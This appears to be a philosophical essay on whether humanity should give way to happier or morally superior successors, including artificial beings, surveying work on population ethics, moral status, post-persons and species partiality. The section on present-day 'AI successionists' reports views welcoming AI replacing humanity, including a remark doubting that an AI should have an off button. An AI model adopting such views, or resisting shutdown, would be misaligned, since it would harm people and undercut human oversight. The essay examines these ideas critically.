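More virtuous beings might also do less harm. If they hurt each other less, their welfare would normally be higher than humans', but we have assumed that it is not. The figures leave out other animals, however. If the 100 humans kept hens whose suffering counted as −3,000, the human future would be worth 3,000 and the virtuous successors' future 6,000. The successors' virtue would then matter because it prevented the hens' suffering, and a law against battery cages might do the same without replacing anyone.

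The population with higher well-being can also be the less virtuous one. For example, a village might have 100 generous people with a painful hereditary joint disease, each with a welfare of 40. Their successors could be 100 healthy but selfish people, each with a welfare of 80, a figure that already accounts for any happiness they lose by being selfish. Shiller's principle favours replacing the generous people with the selfish ones, even though the selfish ones are morally worse.

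The same argument applies to other species. In a footnote, Shiller describes a stronger thesis that he considers about as plausible, under which we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and devote the planet's resources to artificial creatures. He thinks it would be good to replace wild animals too, because their lives are desperate and uncertain. (This fits awkwardly with his suggestion that much of the planet could return to its natural state.) The stronger thesis would require eradicating deer, although they have done nothing wrong. If humans ought to make way for happier beings, the reason is the same, and our wars and slaughterhouses matter only insofar as they make lives worse.

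### Doubts about creating happy beings

Shiller cites philosophers who think we have reason to create as many happy people as possible, but he doesn't commit to their view, and many others reject it. In the abstract of a paper, the philosopher Owen Clifton notes the common objection that we have reason to make people happy, but no reason to create people because they would be happy. If a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, their decision deprives nobody of happiness. Clifton also points out that a dystopia with a large enough population might contain more total happiness than a utopia, although saving the utopia would matter much more.

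The philosopher Johann Frick develops the first of these doubts in *On the survival of humanity* (2017). He accepts that creating a happy life doesn't generally make the world better, and explains this by treating well-being as a conditional value. If someone exists, it matters that her life goes well, but this gives us no reason to create her so that there will be more well-being. His view seems to undermine some of Shiller's argument, but part of it survives.

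An example from Frick's notes, with names added, compares two outcomes. In the first, Ana has a welfare of 5, Ben has 3, and Cleo never exists. In the second, Ana has 5, Cleo has 5, and Ben never exists. Frick thinks the second outcome is better because the people who exist in it do better, even though they are not all the same people. On this view, the value of well-being depends on someone existing, but not on who that person is.

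If 100 successors at 90 replaced 100 humans at 60, the population would stay the same size, so on Frick's account of well-being the successors' future would be better in that respect, just as Cleo's 5 is better than Ben's 3. He rejects the general assumption that adding another 200 happy successors would improve it further. The totals in the table differ by 21,000, of which 3,000 comes from the higher welfare of the first 100 successors and 18,000 from the extra 200. Doubts about creating happy beings therefore remove most of the successors' advantage in total welfare, but there is still a reason to prefer happier beings when somebody is going to exist anyway.

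Even this would not apply if humanity died out without successors, because there would be no low welfare to improve. The doubts therefore make it harder to explain why an empty planet would be worse than either population, which is why Frick looks for another reason to want humanity to survive.

### Keeping what is valuable

Frick bases this reason on his view that humanity is valuable for its own sake, partly because of its capacities for language, moral thought, art and science and its sense of history. According to Finneron-Burns, Frick wants humanity to survive "in a flourishing state" rather than merely endure in grim conditions. Frick also imagines humans continuing as separate generations, each starting from scratch and unaware that the others ever existed. He thinks the species would survive but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost.

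We don't usually replace valuable things whenever we can get something better. Suppose a museum has a fine medieval tapestry, and a weaver offers to unpick it and use the wool to make a finer one. Most people would refuse, although they would be delighted if she made the new tapestry from other wool. If humanity deserves the conservative kind of care that Mogensen describes, we could welcome artificial beings who joined us and still object to being replaced by them.

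A defender of replacement could answer that artificial beings would have all the capacities Frick admires and could remember our history. This doesn't refute Frick, because we would still have a reason to keep the original tapestry even if an exact copy had every quality we admired in it. But it does mean that he can't rely on the capacities alone and needs to say that humanity matters as the particular thing that has them.

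Frick also doesn't say how strong our reasons to preserve humanity are. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that views like Frick's will face conflicts between the additional value of humanity and the welfare of future lives, and can't plausibly resolve them. In Shiller's case, for example, if preserving 100 humans means giving up 300 successors at 90, it isn't clear whether humanity's value is large enough to justify this, or how anyone could find out. Fanciullo prefers to base our reasons for preventing extinction only on the welfare of future lives. That avoids the conflict, but then humans have no special place in the future, and we should hand it over whenever somebody else would make better use of it.

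The small human community would avoid most of the conflict, because it would preserve humanity while barely reducing the successors' welfare. It is less clear whether the community could flourish. Renaissance Florence produced extraordinary art with fewer than 100,000 people, but it could trade with and learn from the rest of Europe. Forty thousand humans surrounded by much abler beings might thrive as the Florentines did, or they might feel like exhibits in a zoo.

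### Whether the date matters

Shiller appeals to James Lenman to argue that an earlier end to humanity would not be bad in itself. In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) argues that from an impersonal point of view it doesn't matter when humans disappear. We will die out eventually whatever we do. If nobody will be left to miss us in either case, it is hard to explain why the universe should be better because we lasted five million years instead of one million.

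The view that it doesn't matter when humanity ends removes an objection to replacement but gives no reason for it, because nothing is gained by an earlier end either. This view is also most plausible if it doesn't matter how many people ever live, since an earlier end normally means fewer people. But anyone who accepts that can hardly count the large number of artificial beings as an advantage, so Shiller would have to rely on how good each of their lives would be.

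Lenman still thinks that we can reasonably want, from our own position in history, successors who will think about us and our work. Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, describes a similar desire to leave a trace that other people will appreciate. A painter who wants somebody to look at her pictures would take little comfort in knowing that they will hang for a million years on a desolate planet. Artificial beings might look at them with more attention than most humans do, but that would not satisfy her if she wants her own great-grandchildren to see them, or simply wants there to be humans.

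### Danaher's artificial offspring

The desire for someone to come after us can be a reason to create artificial beings. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher bases his case on Samuel Scheffler's idea of a collective afterlife, meaning the people who will live on in this world after we die. Scheffler asks how you would feel if you knew that you would live a long life but everyone on Earth would die thirty days after you, or if the whole human race became infertile. He expects people to be devastated in both cases and to lose interest in many of their projects. There would be less point in searching for a cure for cancer, for example, if nobody would be left to need it. Scheffler concludes that much of what makes our lives meaningful now depends on others living after us.

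Danaher then argues as follows:

1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in our lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that make it more likely that what gives our lives meaning will last.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that make a collective afterlife more likely.
4. Creating artificial offspring is more likely to secure a suitable collective afterlife than having biological children.
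5. So we have reason to create artificial offspring.

Artificial offspring would have to be enough like us to care about what we care about, but they would be less fragile. They might travel to other solar systems, since they wouldn't need oxygen or water and could survive journeys lasting thousands of years. They could be less easily distracted and less weak-willed, so they might finish scientific and artistic projects that we can't. Nobody would have to go through pregnancy to create them. Danaher adds that if Benatar is right about the harms of being alive, these offspring could avoid some of those harms, such as hunger and disease.

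Shiller wants artificial beings to exist because their own lives would be so good, whereas Danaher wants them because of what they would do for the meaning of *our* lives. Danaher is happy for people to have both human and artificial offspring, so his argument gives us no reason to end the species.

Shiller would also welcome successors in a great variety of forms, whereas Danaher thinks they must not be drastically different from us, because they might then lose interest in our projects. This makes it risky to use his argument in favour of morally better beings, since the more they improved on our values, the less certain we could be that they would continue what we had started. Much more compassionate successors might abandon bullfighting and foie gras, which few of us would mind, but they might also decide that opera was a waste of money while anyone was hungry.

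To show that a biological connection isn't necessary, Danaher repeats Scheffler's doomsday story with a next generation made up only of artificial beings. He thinks we would be just as dismayed to learn that a meteor or a computer virus would destroy them thirty days after our deaths. Perhaps we would, if we had come to know them. But the infertility story better tests whether artificial beings could replace human children. If all humans became infertile and artificial beings who shared our values carried on without us, many people would find this far less bleak than an empty planet, but still sadder than a future with human children as well. That reaction supports Danaher's plan to have both more than Shiller's plan to choose between them.

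Danaher should worry more about consciousness. He says that we can only infer other people's experiences from their behaviour, so we should judge artificial offspring by their behaviour too. But we also know that other people have brains like ours and came about as we did. A machine built to imitate human behaviour could pass every behavioural test because of that design, whether or not it was conscious. If our successors weren't conscious, our projects might continue with nobody to enjoy them, which would be awkward for Danaher. Their lack of consciousness would be disastrous for Shiller, because humans would have given up their future for beings with no well-being.

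### Present-day advocates of succession

Some people openly welcome the prospect of AI replacing humanity. The journalist Sigal Samuel described these "AI successionists" in a May 2026 Vox article, *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*. In September 2025, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to replace us. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Vox reports that Faggella called him brave and told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

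In his essays, Faggella has asked for a successor that is conscious and can keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. When Robert Wright interviewed him for NonZero Newsletter (2026), they discussed whether it matters if AI is sentient and which kinds of succession to avoid. Consciousness is also one of Shiller's requirements. But a conscious being that keeps developing might still have a bad life or be ruthless.

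Extinction Bounties' *Modern Proponents of Anti-Humanity Thought*, which opposes such views, quotes similar remarks by the biologist Michael Levin. He urges people to stop worrying about being edged out and to ask "what kind of beings deserve to inherit the future". He also asks what better outcome he could hope for than to give way to a population of highly intelligent, motivated and creative agents. The website objects that a superintelligent AI might instead care only about some trivial goal, such as making paperclips. Levin's questions suggest that he would not welcome such a successor. His use of "deserve" is a more serious problem. Intelligence and creativity may make someone's future more valuable, but they don't entitle her to take what belongs to someone less gifted.

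Richard Sutton, who in 2025 won the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, compares AIs to children. In a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, he replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". Price calls people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics", according to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

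Sutton's remark about DNA may be true, but it doesn't answer the question about killing. People have a right to life because of what they can feel, want and lose, and we can respect that right without thinking their DNA sacred. His comparison with children also works against him, because grown-up children may not kill their parents, however much cleverer they have become, any more than parents may kill them. Shiller's argument wouldn't support AIs that killed humans, since he excludes force and asks only what humans should choose.

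These views don't represent everyone who builds AI. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes a message in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on an internet forum, suggests why some developers are attracted to succession. They may feel torn between their work and its dangers, and the idea that AI is our rightful heir lets them see themselves as heroes. On the podcast The Gray Area, Samuel discusses how successionism borrows from old religious ideas about salvation and transcendence.

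Explanations like these are reasons to examine the arguments carefully, but they can't show that the arguments are wrong. Shiller offers the same kind of explanation for opposition to replacement when he compares our attachment to our own species with biases in favour of our own race or sex. Even if a developer believes in succession because it flatters her, or a parent rejects it because he loves his children, that doesn't settle whether human lives should give way to happier ones.

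## Whether morally better beings have stronger claims

Shiller asks what humans should choose before any successors exist. Once successors exist, they can lose their lives and homes just as we can, and if there isn't enough land, energy or medicine for everybody, some will go without. Whether the morally better group should come first depends on what "morally better" means. It can mean having a better character or a greater capacity for morality, and these have very different effects on what others owe someone.

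### Character and capacity

A swindler who reads people's feelings perfectly and uses this skill to rob them has a large capacity for morality but very little virtue, while a sweet-natured four-year-old has much virtue but a small capacity. The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2012) makes a similar distinction in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*. Enhancing people's moral *dispositions*, as Persson and Savulescu propose, would improve how they behave, whereas enhancing their moral *status* would increase what others owe them.

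Moral status is the standing that makes a being matter for its own sake and determines how strong its claims are. A rock has none, a sheep has some, and ordinary adults have what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* calls full moral status. Most theories base this status on capacities. According to *The ethics of killing human/great-ape chimeras for their organs*, philosophers commonly identify persons by abilities such as reasoning, language use, self-awareness, running one's own life, living with others and acting as a moral agent. Kindness isn't on this list, and someone who can recognise moral reasons but ignores them every day is still a moral agent.

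A cruel person and a kind one have the same right to life. Conduct can matter in other ways, since someone who commits a crime may lose his liberty. But if conduct determined moral status, killing a man would become slightly more wrong whenever he gave to charity and slightly less wrong whenever he lied. Character mostly doesn't count in medical ethics either. Under the Geneva Conventions, army doctors may prioritize some of the wounded over others only for urgent medical reasons, so a soldier who has just burned down a village may be treated before one who tried to stop him. In the early 1960s, a Seattle committee that rationed kidney dialysis considered factors like patients' income and church work, and critics still cite it as an example of how not to allocate medical care.

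Successors who were merely kinder than us would therefore have the same status as we do. Successors with much greater moral *capacities* are a harder case, because these theories base status on capacities.

### Buchanan's threshold

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan treats being a person as a threshold. Anyone who can reason about what to do, hold others to account and answer for their own actions is a person, no matter how well they do these things. Similarly, a sixty-year-old is no more a legal adult than a nineteen-year-old. Humans already differ greatly in how well they reason, and we don't rank their rights accordingly. Buchanan infers that improving these abilities far beyond the human range would produce an enhanced person with the same status as everyone else.

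McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, worries that this is too convenient for us. He imagines "supra-persons" (most writers call them post-persons) whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the most intelligent animals. If our abilities explain why people may sacrifice a chimpanzee but not a human being, the abilities of post-persons might likewise give them a higher moral status than ours.

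McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that merely having *more* of the abilities we already have would not raise a being's moral status. But human self-consciousness seems to have emerged from the combined improvement of abilities found in other animals, so further improvements might also produce something new. For example, post-persons might directly experience other individuals' mental states while reflecting on them from their own point of view. This would be a better basis for moral agency than empathy, since a being who could feel what a hen feels would hardly need an argument against battery cages. McMahan admits that such speculations prove nothing, but he still finds it suspicious that humans draw a line just below themselves and deny that there could be another above them.

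McMahan also points out that hardly anyone believes people are strictly inviolable. Suppose it is permissible to kill one innocent person if nothing else would stop the murder of about 1,000 others. He thinks it might then be permissible to kill a human to save only 950 or 900 post-persons, while killing a post-person might be permissible only to save 1,100 or even 2,000 humans.

These judgments don't isolate moral status, however, because McMahan also supposes that post-persons live longer and can have much better lives. Saving 900 post-persons may prevent a greater loss than saving 1,000 humans, even if both groups have the same moral status.

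### Accountability in degrees

The philosopher David DeGrazia challenged Buchanan by describing post-persons in the year 2145. They are impartial whenever morality requires it, judge as well in a crisis as at leisure, and regard weakness of will as a psychological disorder. To them, we would seem barely accountable. Buchanan could say that even barely accountable beings are above the threshold. But a well-trained dog is slightly accountable too, since we expect it not to bite our friends. If the dog's low accountability justifies giving it a lower status than ours, our own might justify giving us a lower status than post-persons. DeGrazia concludes that post-persons would have about as much reason to rank themselves above us as we have to rank ourselves above animals.

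Buchanan (2012), in *Still unconvinced, but still tentative*, replies that being able to respond to reasons at all greatly changes how others may treat someone. They must reason with her instead of manipulating her, and can force her to do things only under special conditions. He can't see what further protection of comparable importance a being would gain by responding to reasons better. He also thinks DeGrazia faces a dilemma. If every difference in accountability changes a being's status, there are indefinitely many ranks, and presumably some humans outrank others. If status instead rises at a second threshold, DeGrazia needs to say where that threshold is.

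The first half of the dilemma is a good reason to reject a smooth scale. The second half is weaker, because a threshold may exist even if we can't locate it. Agar develops this point using a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Douglas. Beyond a *strong* threshold, no improvement affects status. Beyond a *weak* threshold, moderate improvements don't affect status, but very large ones could. A language school uses weak thresholds when it puts students with different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class and the best students in the advanced class. Similarly, humans could all have equal status because the differences between us are only moderate. Our equality is therefore compatible with both kinds of threshold, and doesn't show that no higher status is possible.

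Agar thinks a class above persons probably exists, because we already recognise three classes (rocks, animals that can feel, and persons) and practical reasoning could improve without limit. This is weak evidence, since each step up so far has added a new kind of ability, first to feel and then to reason about what to do, and we don't know whether there is another kind to add.

He has an explanation for why nobody can say what the next ability would be. In *Why we can't really say what post-persons are*, he argues that mere persons can't understand the criteria for a status above their own. Anyone who really understood a higher form of practical reasoning could do some of it, and so would already qualify. He therefore recommends deferring to much cleverer beings if they sincerely tell us that they have a higher status, just as he believes mathematicians who say that 0.999… equals 1. But the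 mathematicians have no stake in the answer, and they can lead a doubtful student through the proof. The post-persons would be ruling on their own rank, for reasons we couldn't follow. People who believed that their race or class was naturally superior were often perfectly sincere. (The effect of enhancement could also go the other way. *Weak transhumanism* mentions an argument by J. Gray that radical enhancement might *lower* a person's moral status.)

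### Doing without ranks

DeGrazia is inclined to abandon levels of status. He prefers the view that every being that can feel has the same status, but some have more or stronger interests than others. If a lifeboat carrying four people and a dog will sink unless the people throw one of the five overboard, they should throw out the dog, because a person has more to lose by dying.

This view avoids the insult of ranking us lower, but most of the danger remains. Douglas points out that beings like those of 2145 would probably have many more interests than we do, and stronger ones, so others could owe them much more. He adds that our dislike of being outranked is no evidence that nobody could outrank us. *Misadventures of Sentience* argues that having interests can also be a matter of degree, because interests differ in strength and complexity. If so, it isn't obvious that having them gives everyone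 equal status.

Shelly Kagan accepts a graded account, on which a harm is worse when a human suffers it than when a dog suffers an equally severe one. The same principle could make a successor's toothache matter more than an equally painful human one. The philosopher Harry Lloyd argues that our intuitions support Kagan's principle less than they seem to. When we put a woman's toothache before a dog's, we may be thinking of her lost sleep and her important meeting the next day. If we imagine that the two pains are exactly the same and affect nothing else, it is much less clear that hers is worse.

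Whichever theory is right, status belongs to individuals. A newborn successor might have fewer capacities than a human adult, and McMahan notes that a severely impaired post-person might be psychologically indistinguishable from one of us. Even if most successors are superior, their advocate can't count them all as superior unless species membership matters. McMahan thinks it would be strange if it did, since we would then need a biologist to tell us what status a post-person had.

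### Agar's case against creating post-persons

Agar thinks post-persons are possible but argues that creating them would be wrong. He assumes that they would treat humans exactly as humans deserve, and thinks that even this could be terrible for us.

Most people accept that sacrificing someone can be permissible in what McMahan calls a supreme emergency, such as when a reactor will destroy a town unless a few workers die. Agar adds *supreme opportunities*, in which a sacrifice would bring a great benefit instead of preventing a disaster. We don't allow lethal experiments on one person to find a cure for others, but scientists perform such experiments on rhesus monkeys. We would be excellent experimental subjects for post-persons because we are their close relatives, and if they stood above us as we stand above monkeys, they might be entitled to experiment on us.

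Whether it would still be wrong to sacrifice people for such benefits after post-persons arrived depends on *why* it is wrong now. One explanation is that people are capable of practical reason, which would still be true. The other is that they have the highest status of anyone involved, which would no longer be true. Agar prefers the second because he sees a pattern in which beings of lower status may be used to benefit those of higher status: we may feed carrots to rabbits, and experiment on monkeys for the sake of humans. But the first explanation fits these cases equally well, since neither carrots nor monkeys are capable of practical reason in the relevant sense. We have never observed a case in which one being capable of practical reason had lower status than another, so we can't infer from the pattern what would be permissible in such a case.

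If Agar is right, the human subjects of these experiments could not complain about the post-persons, who would be within their rights, but could complain about the earlier people who created the post-persons. Post-persons' needs would take precedence over ours, but since nobody is obliged to create post-persons, we are free to prevent those needs from arising.

In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) replies that humans might be better off overall even if they became easier to sacrifice. Suppose 1,000 people a year catch a disease and 900 of them die. Successors discover a cure, treat all their own patients first, and have enough left for 500 humans. If 90 percent of the other 500 still die, 450 people die each year instead of 900, even though humans now have lower priority for treatment.

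Agar doubts that we would receive such benefits, because monkeys get so little from the research done on them. A doctor who put a monkey ahead of a human on the waiting list for a Parkinson's treatment would face strong objections. Douglas answers that humans often mistreat animals, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anybody, so we should consider how monkeys would fare if people always treated them as morality requires. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that monkeys would fare well. Agar could still be right if morality requires little compensation for permissible experiments.

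Douglas also argues that the harm to humans might be outweighed. He imagines a world with animals but no people, where a godlike observer could create some. The animals would be worse off, but many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives. Douglas thinks it isn't clear that creating them would be wrong, and that the same could be true of creating post-persons. This argument will be less persuasive to anyone who doubts that we have reason to create people because they would be happy, or who agrees with Benatar that we shouldn't create harmful species. Douglas avoids the first doubt with a further argument that if existing people *became* post-persons, the change would benefit them by making it harder to justify sacrificing them.

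In another reply, *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?*, Persson (2013) grants that a higher status is possible and challenges only the claim that the consequences would be bad enough to make creating post-persons wrong. In *We must not create beings with moral standing superior to our own*, Agar (2013) responds to Persson's earlier challenge to Agar's book *Humanity's End*, which argues that predictable harms to unenhanced humans justify a ban on radical enhancement. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2012), in *The perils of post-persons*, sides with Agar and marvels that some philosophers are willing to contemplate their own obsolescence. Sparrow thinks post-persons are easier to imagine and more dangerous than Agar allows.

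### One dose of medicine

Suppose a doctor has one dose of medicine. Maria, a human, and Tal, a successor whose ancestors were human, will each die without it. Neither owns the dose or arrived first, and the doctor has no ties to either.

If Tal is merely kinder than Maria, theories that base status on capacities give him no priority, and the doctor should toss a coin. Feldman's theory might favour Tal, because his future happiness would be more deserved, but a hospital that followed it would repeat the mistake of the Seattle committee.

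Suppose that Tal's moral capacities are also far greater than Maria's. On Buchanan's view, the doctor should still toss a coin, since both patients are persons. On DeGrazia's preferred view, the doctor should ask who would lose more by dying. If each patient would have forty equally good years, she should toss a coin, but if Tal would have two hundred, she should probably save him.

If Tal has a slightly higher status, he has a somewhat stronger claim. McMahan's numbers concern killing, but we can use them to estimate roughly how much stronger. If saving 900 post-persons matters as much as saving 1,000 humans, each post-person counts for about 1.1 humans. The doctor could give Tal the dose, or she could hold a lottery weighted by status, in which he would have about a 53 percent chance. If a post-person counted for two humans, his chance would be about 67 percent. If the gap were as wide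 as Agar fears, Maria would be in the position of the monkey with Parkinson's disease, and would get medicine only when no successor needed it.

The survival of both groups could also depend on the dose. Suppose that everybody has caught the disease, and that anyone who recovers will carry antibodies that can cure the rest of their own kind but not the other kind. There are 8 billion humans and 1 million successors.

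| View | One human, one successor | 8 billion humans, 1 million successors |
|---|---|---|
| All persons have equal status | Toss a coin | Save the humans |
| A successor counts for two humans | Save the successor, or give him two chances in three | Save the humans |
| Equal status, but interests differ | Save whoever would lose more | Save the humans, unless each successor would lose over 8,000 times as much |
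| Successors are as far above humans as humans are above monkeys | Save the successor | Probably save the successors |

The right-hand column assumes that it is better to save more lives. The philosopher John Taurek denied this, and would have tossed a coin even to choose between saving one stranger and saving five. If there were instead 8 billion successors and 1 million humans, every view in the table would favour the successors, even the view that they are merely our equals. Unless the gap in status is enormous, the size of the two groups matters much more than which group is better.

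If there are instead a million of each, the first view again recommends tossing a coin, while the second favours the successors. The prospect of extinction doesn't break the tie on the first view. If a species has no rights of its own, extinction adds to the deaths only the loss of a valuable kind of life and of the descendants people hoped for, and both groups face that loss.

The doctor might still think about what the survivors would do. If the humans would slaughter billions of animals a year and the successors would harm none, she has a strong reason to save the successors. But this reason depends on the animals' interests, and would apply equally if she had to choose between a million people who are vegetarian and a million who eat meat. We would be appalled by a doctor who refused to treat one patient because he ate meat. It is harder to say that she should ignore the animals' whole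 future when choosing which of two species will survive.

All of this assumes that nobody owns the dose. If Maria owns it and needs it to live, Tal may not take it from her, however virtuous he is. If both are persons of equal status, it doesn't matter that he would have won the coin toss at the hospital. Only a very wide gap in status might allow him to take it, as people now take forests from monkeys.

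### Whether they would insist on priority

Buchanan thinks that beings as good as DeGrazia's post-persons might solve many of our problems. They wouldn't exploit us, and they would limit how far they interfered for our own good because they would understand how attached we are to running our own lives. He adds that even if their arrival left us worse off, they wouldn't necessarily have wronged us, since we might only have lost privileges we never deserved.

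Successors' good character is less reassuring if Agar is right about status, because even a conscientious doctor treats human patients before monkeys. But someone with a stronger claim doesn't have to insist on it. Tal could tell the doctor to give Maria the dose, and we might expect successors to do this more often the more generous they were. If Tal demanded the dose on the grounds that he was the better person, Maria might reasonably begin to doubt that he was.

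However, Tal can give up only his own claim. If his daughter were the patient, he would have no right to give up hers. An official distributing medicine to a million successors would be in a similar position, because her job would be to give them what they were due. So if successors really had the stronger claim, their kindness would protect humans better in private dealings than in public policy.

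They might also take priority in politics without meaning us any harm. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, observes that adults don't let children vote and run political institutions in which some people with cognitive disabilities can't take part because they are too complicated. Much abler beings might think they were just as entitled to set up institutions that we couldn't follow. Human goodness might also count for less among them. *Moral enhancement and those left behind* argues that if many people became morally better, standards of praise and blame would rise. A woman who gives a tenth of her income to charity is admirable now, but she might seem stingy among successors who each gave half.

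Humans take their priority over animals very far. McMahan notes that Americans make most farm animals suffer for long periods for the extra pleasure of meals with meat over meals without it, a difference he considers trivial. Morally better successors would presumably not make us suffer for something so minor, even if they outranked us. They might still take the single dose of medicine, but that would harm humans far less than our priority now harms chickens.

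## Whether humans may favour their own species

The doctor with one dose of medicine had no ties to either patient. Suppose instead that the doctor bought the dose herself and that Maria is her sister. Most people would think she may give it to Maria, even if Tal would live longer. She needn't believe that her sister matters more than other people's sisters. Philosophers call this partiality, which means giving extra weight to someone because of one's relation to her. If humans may be similarly partial to humanity, they can admit that successors would be better and still prefer that humanity go on.

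### Important to us

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended a preference for humans in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture that appeared in print after his death in 2003. He begins with the old assumption that humans matter to the universe. Renaissance admirers of human dignity made this assumption, and so did Martin Luther, who thought humans were wretched sinners but that God cared intensely about their condition. Williams denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans could be important. But then there is none from which they could be unimportant either. People who find human life absurd because the universe is so vast think we have failed a test of cosmic significance, when no such test exists. (The philosopher Frank Ramsey said that the size of the universe impressed him less than it impressed some of his friends, perhaps because he weighed 240 pounds.)

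On this view, putting humans first need only mean that they are "more important to us". A father who buys birthday presents for his own children isn't claiming that they are the most important children in the world.

If Williams is right, it is also a mistake to ask which population would be better from no one's particular point of view. But this doesn't by itself favour humanity. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes on the lecture, points out that people who deny that humans matter more are also judging from a human point of view. Similarly, someone may prefer kinder successors because they value kindness, without believing that kindness has value independent of anyone's point of view.

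A more familiar objection is that "she's one of us" is no better a reason than "he's white". The philosopher Peter Singer calls the preference for humans speciesism, by analogy with racism and sexism. Williams replies that racists seldom treated race as a reason in itself. When they had to justify themselves, they claimed that black people were less intelligent, or something else that might have been relevant if true. By contrast, when we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without needing to know anything more about them. Williams grants that this difference doesn't prove his case, since critics could say it only shows how deep the prejudice goes.

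Williams also argues that the critics' alternative has no firmer basis. Singer would have us consider each individual's capacities, such as rationality and self-awareness, instead of its species. Williams asks why those capacities should count. We value them, but we also value human beings. Anyone who answers that the world is simply better with rational beings in it is again supposing that our qualities are "being cheered on by the universe". The teaching notes include the objection that someone who values human life because it creates complex cultures is giving a reason, whereas someone who values it because it is human is not. They add that we can use the same standard to value other animals with culture above those without it. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that culture would matter if nobody valued it.

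### Superior visitors

So far humans have only had to decide how to treat other species, because no other species can ask us to justify ourselves. Williams imagines visitors from space who can. He thinks it would be crazy to debate their rights if they wanted to eat us. He quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that if a tiger attacked him, he would defend "not my right, but myself". The case is harder if the visitors are kind and helpful but unforgettably disgusting, and want to live very close to us.

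Williams also imagines visitors who are pleasant to look at, benevolent, and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned from long experience that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams expects that humans would divide into collaborators, who accept on principle, and resisters, who organise under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". The resisters would be like a people defending its identity against a larger group that wants to absorb it. Williams thinks we already have this loyalty to our species, but seldom need to put it into words because no other creature on Earth has a rival loyalty. He admits that group loyalties often come with lies and violence.

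Shared principles might not settle the dispute between humans and the visitors, since the best course under those principles might only be for the two groups to leave each other alone. But if the groups had to live together, our prejudices could turn out to lead to injustice by those shared principles, and Williams accepts that the collaborators would then be right.

In Williams's last case, the visitors are fair-minded, know our history well, and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Williams doesn't say that such visitors would reach this conclusion, or that people with universal moral principles would have to agree. But he doesn't see how those people could be sure that their reluctance to agree was not just another self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

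Williams ends by warning that hopes for self-improvement can be close to self-hatred. He argues that people who want to justify every aspect of human life to a higher authority will either deceive themselves that they have succeeded or despise humanity for failing. Williams loathes many things about human beings, but he does not loathe their sense of identity as a species.

The warning doesn't count against ordinary reform, since a woman can give up smoking without hating herself. It is more relevant to replacement, which means wanting somebody else to take humanity's place rather than wanting humanity to improve. Even so, a person could want better successors out of generosity towards them, as Shiller seems to.

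### Which side does what is right

Singer says we should reject the tribal instinct and answer Williams's question with "I'm on the side that does what is right" (quoted in Grau 2016, *A Sensible Speciesism?*). He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing us, but says that if there really were none, we should accept the verdict. Savulescu suggests instead that people could resist out of self-interest, as a soldier might have most reason to desert even if morality required him to die for his country. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether universal moral principles could justify resistance.

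Moral principles that don't favour humans can still justify resisting the visitors in Williams's last case, if those principles include rights. Anyone who believes that people have a right not to be killed can say that the visitors would wrong their victims, and would wrong them just as much if the victims belonged to another species. The resisters could then be in the right. The case is therefore hardest for utilitarians, who would in principle sacrifice anybody for a large enough benefit. But a right not to be killed doesn't support an objection to voluntary replacement, where nobody kills anyone. Someone who objects to that needs a reason for wanting humans in particular to go on.

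Williams also criticises how utilitarians correct for bias by imagining an observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. He thinks that feeling all that suffering for even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu reply that the observer would take on all the happiness too. Grau doubts that this would console anyone in such torment. He compares it to the scene in Dostoevsky's novel where Ivan Karamazov asks his brother whether he would agree to torture one small child to death to make everyone happy.

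But a judgment can be correct even if nobody could bear to feel everything it takes into account. A nurse can share out painkillers fairly without feeling all the pain on her ward, which would make her unable to work. Williams is more convincing when he says that we couldn't stay sane if we cared equally about all suffering. This is a good reason to permit some partiality, though it leaves open whether to favour our species or only our friends.

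### Whether species membership is arbitrary

Savulescu argues that species boundaries depend on chromosomes or on who can interbreed with whom, and that these facts have no moral importance. He asks us to imagine discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't be very bothered. Grau agrees, but thinks this shows only that the *scientific* idea of a species doesn't matter. People had an everyday idea of a human being long before they knew about chromosomes, and the silicon neighbours would fall under it. Patrone (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, and Grau notes that she too denies that Williams had a simple biological concept in mind.

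This reply makes the preference for humans less arbitrary, but also less useful as an argument against replacement. If people made of silicon can count as human because they have always lived among us as neighbours, artificial children raised in human families might come to count as human too.

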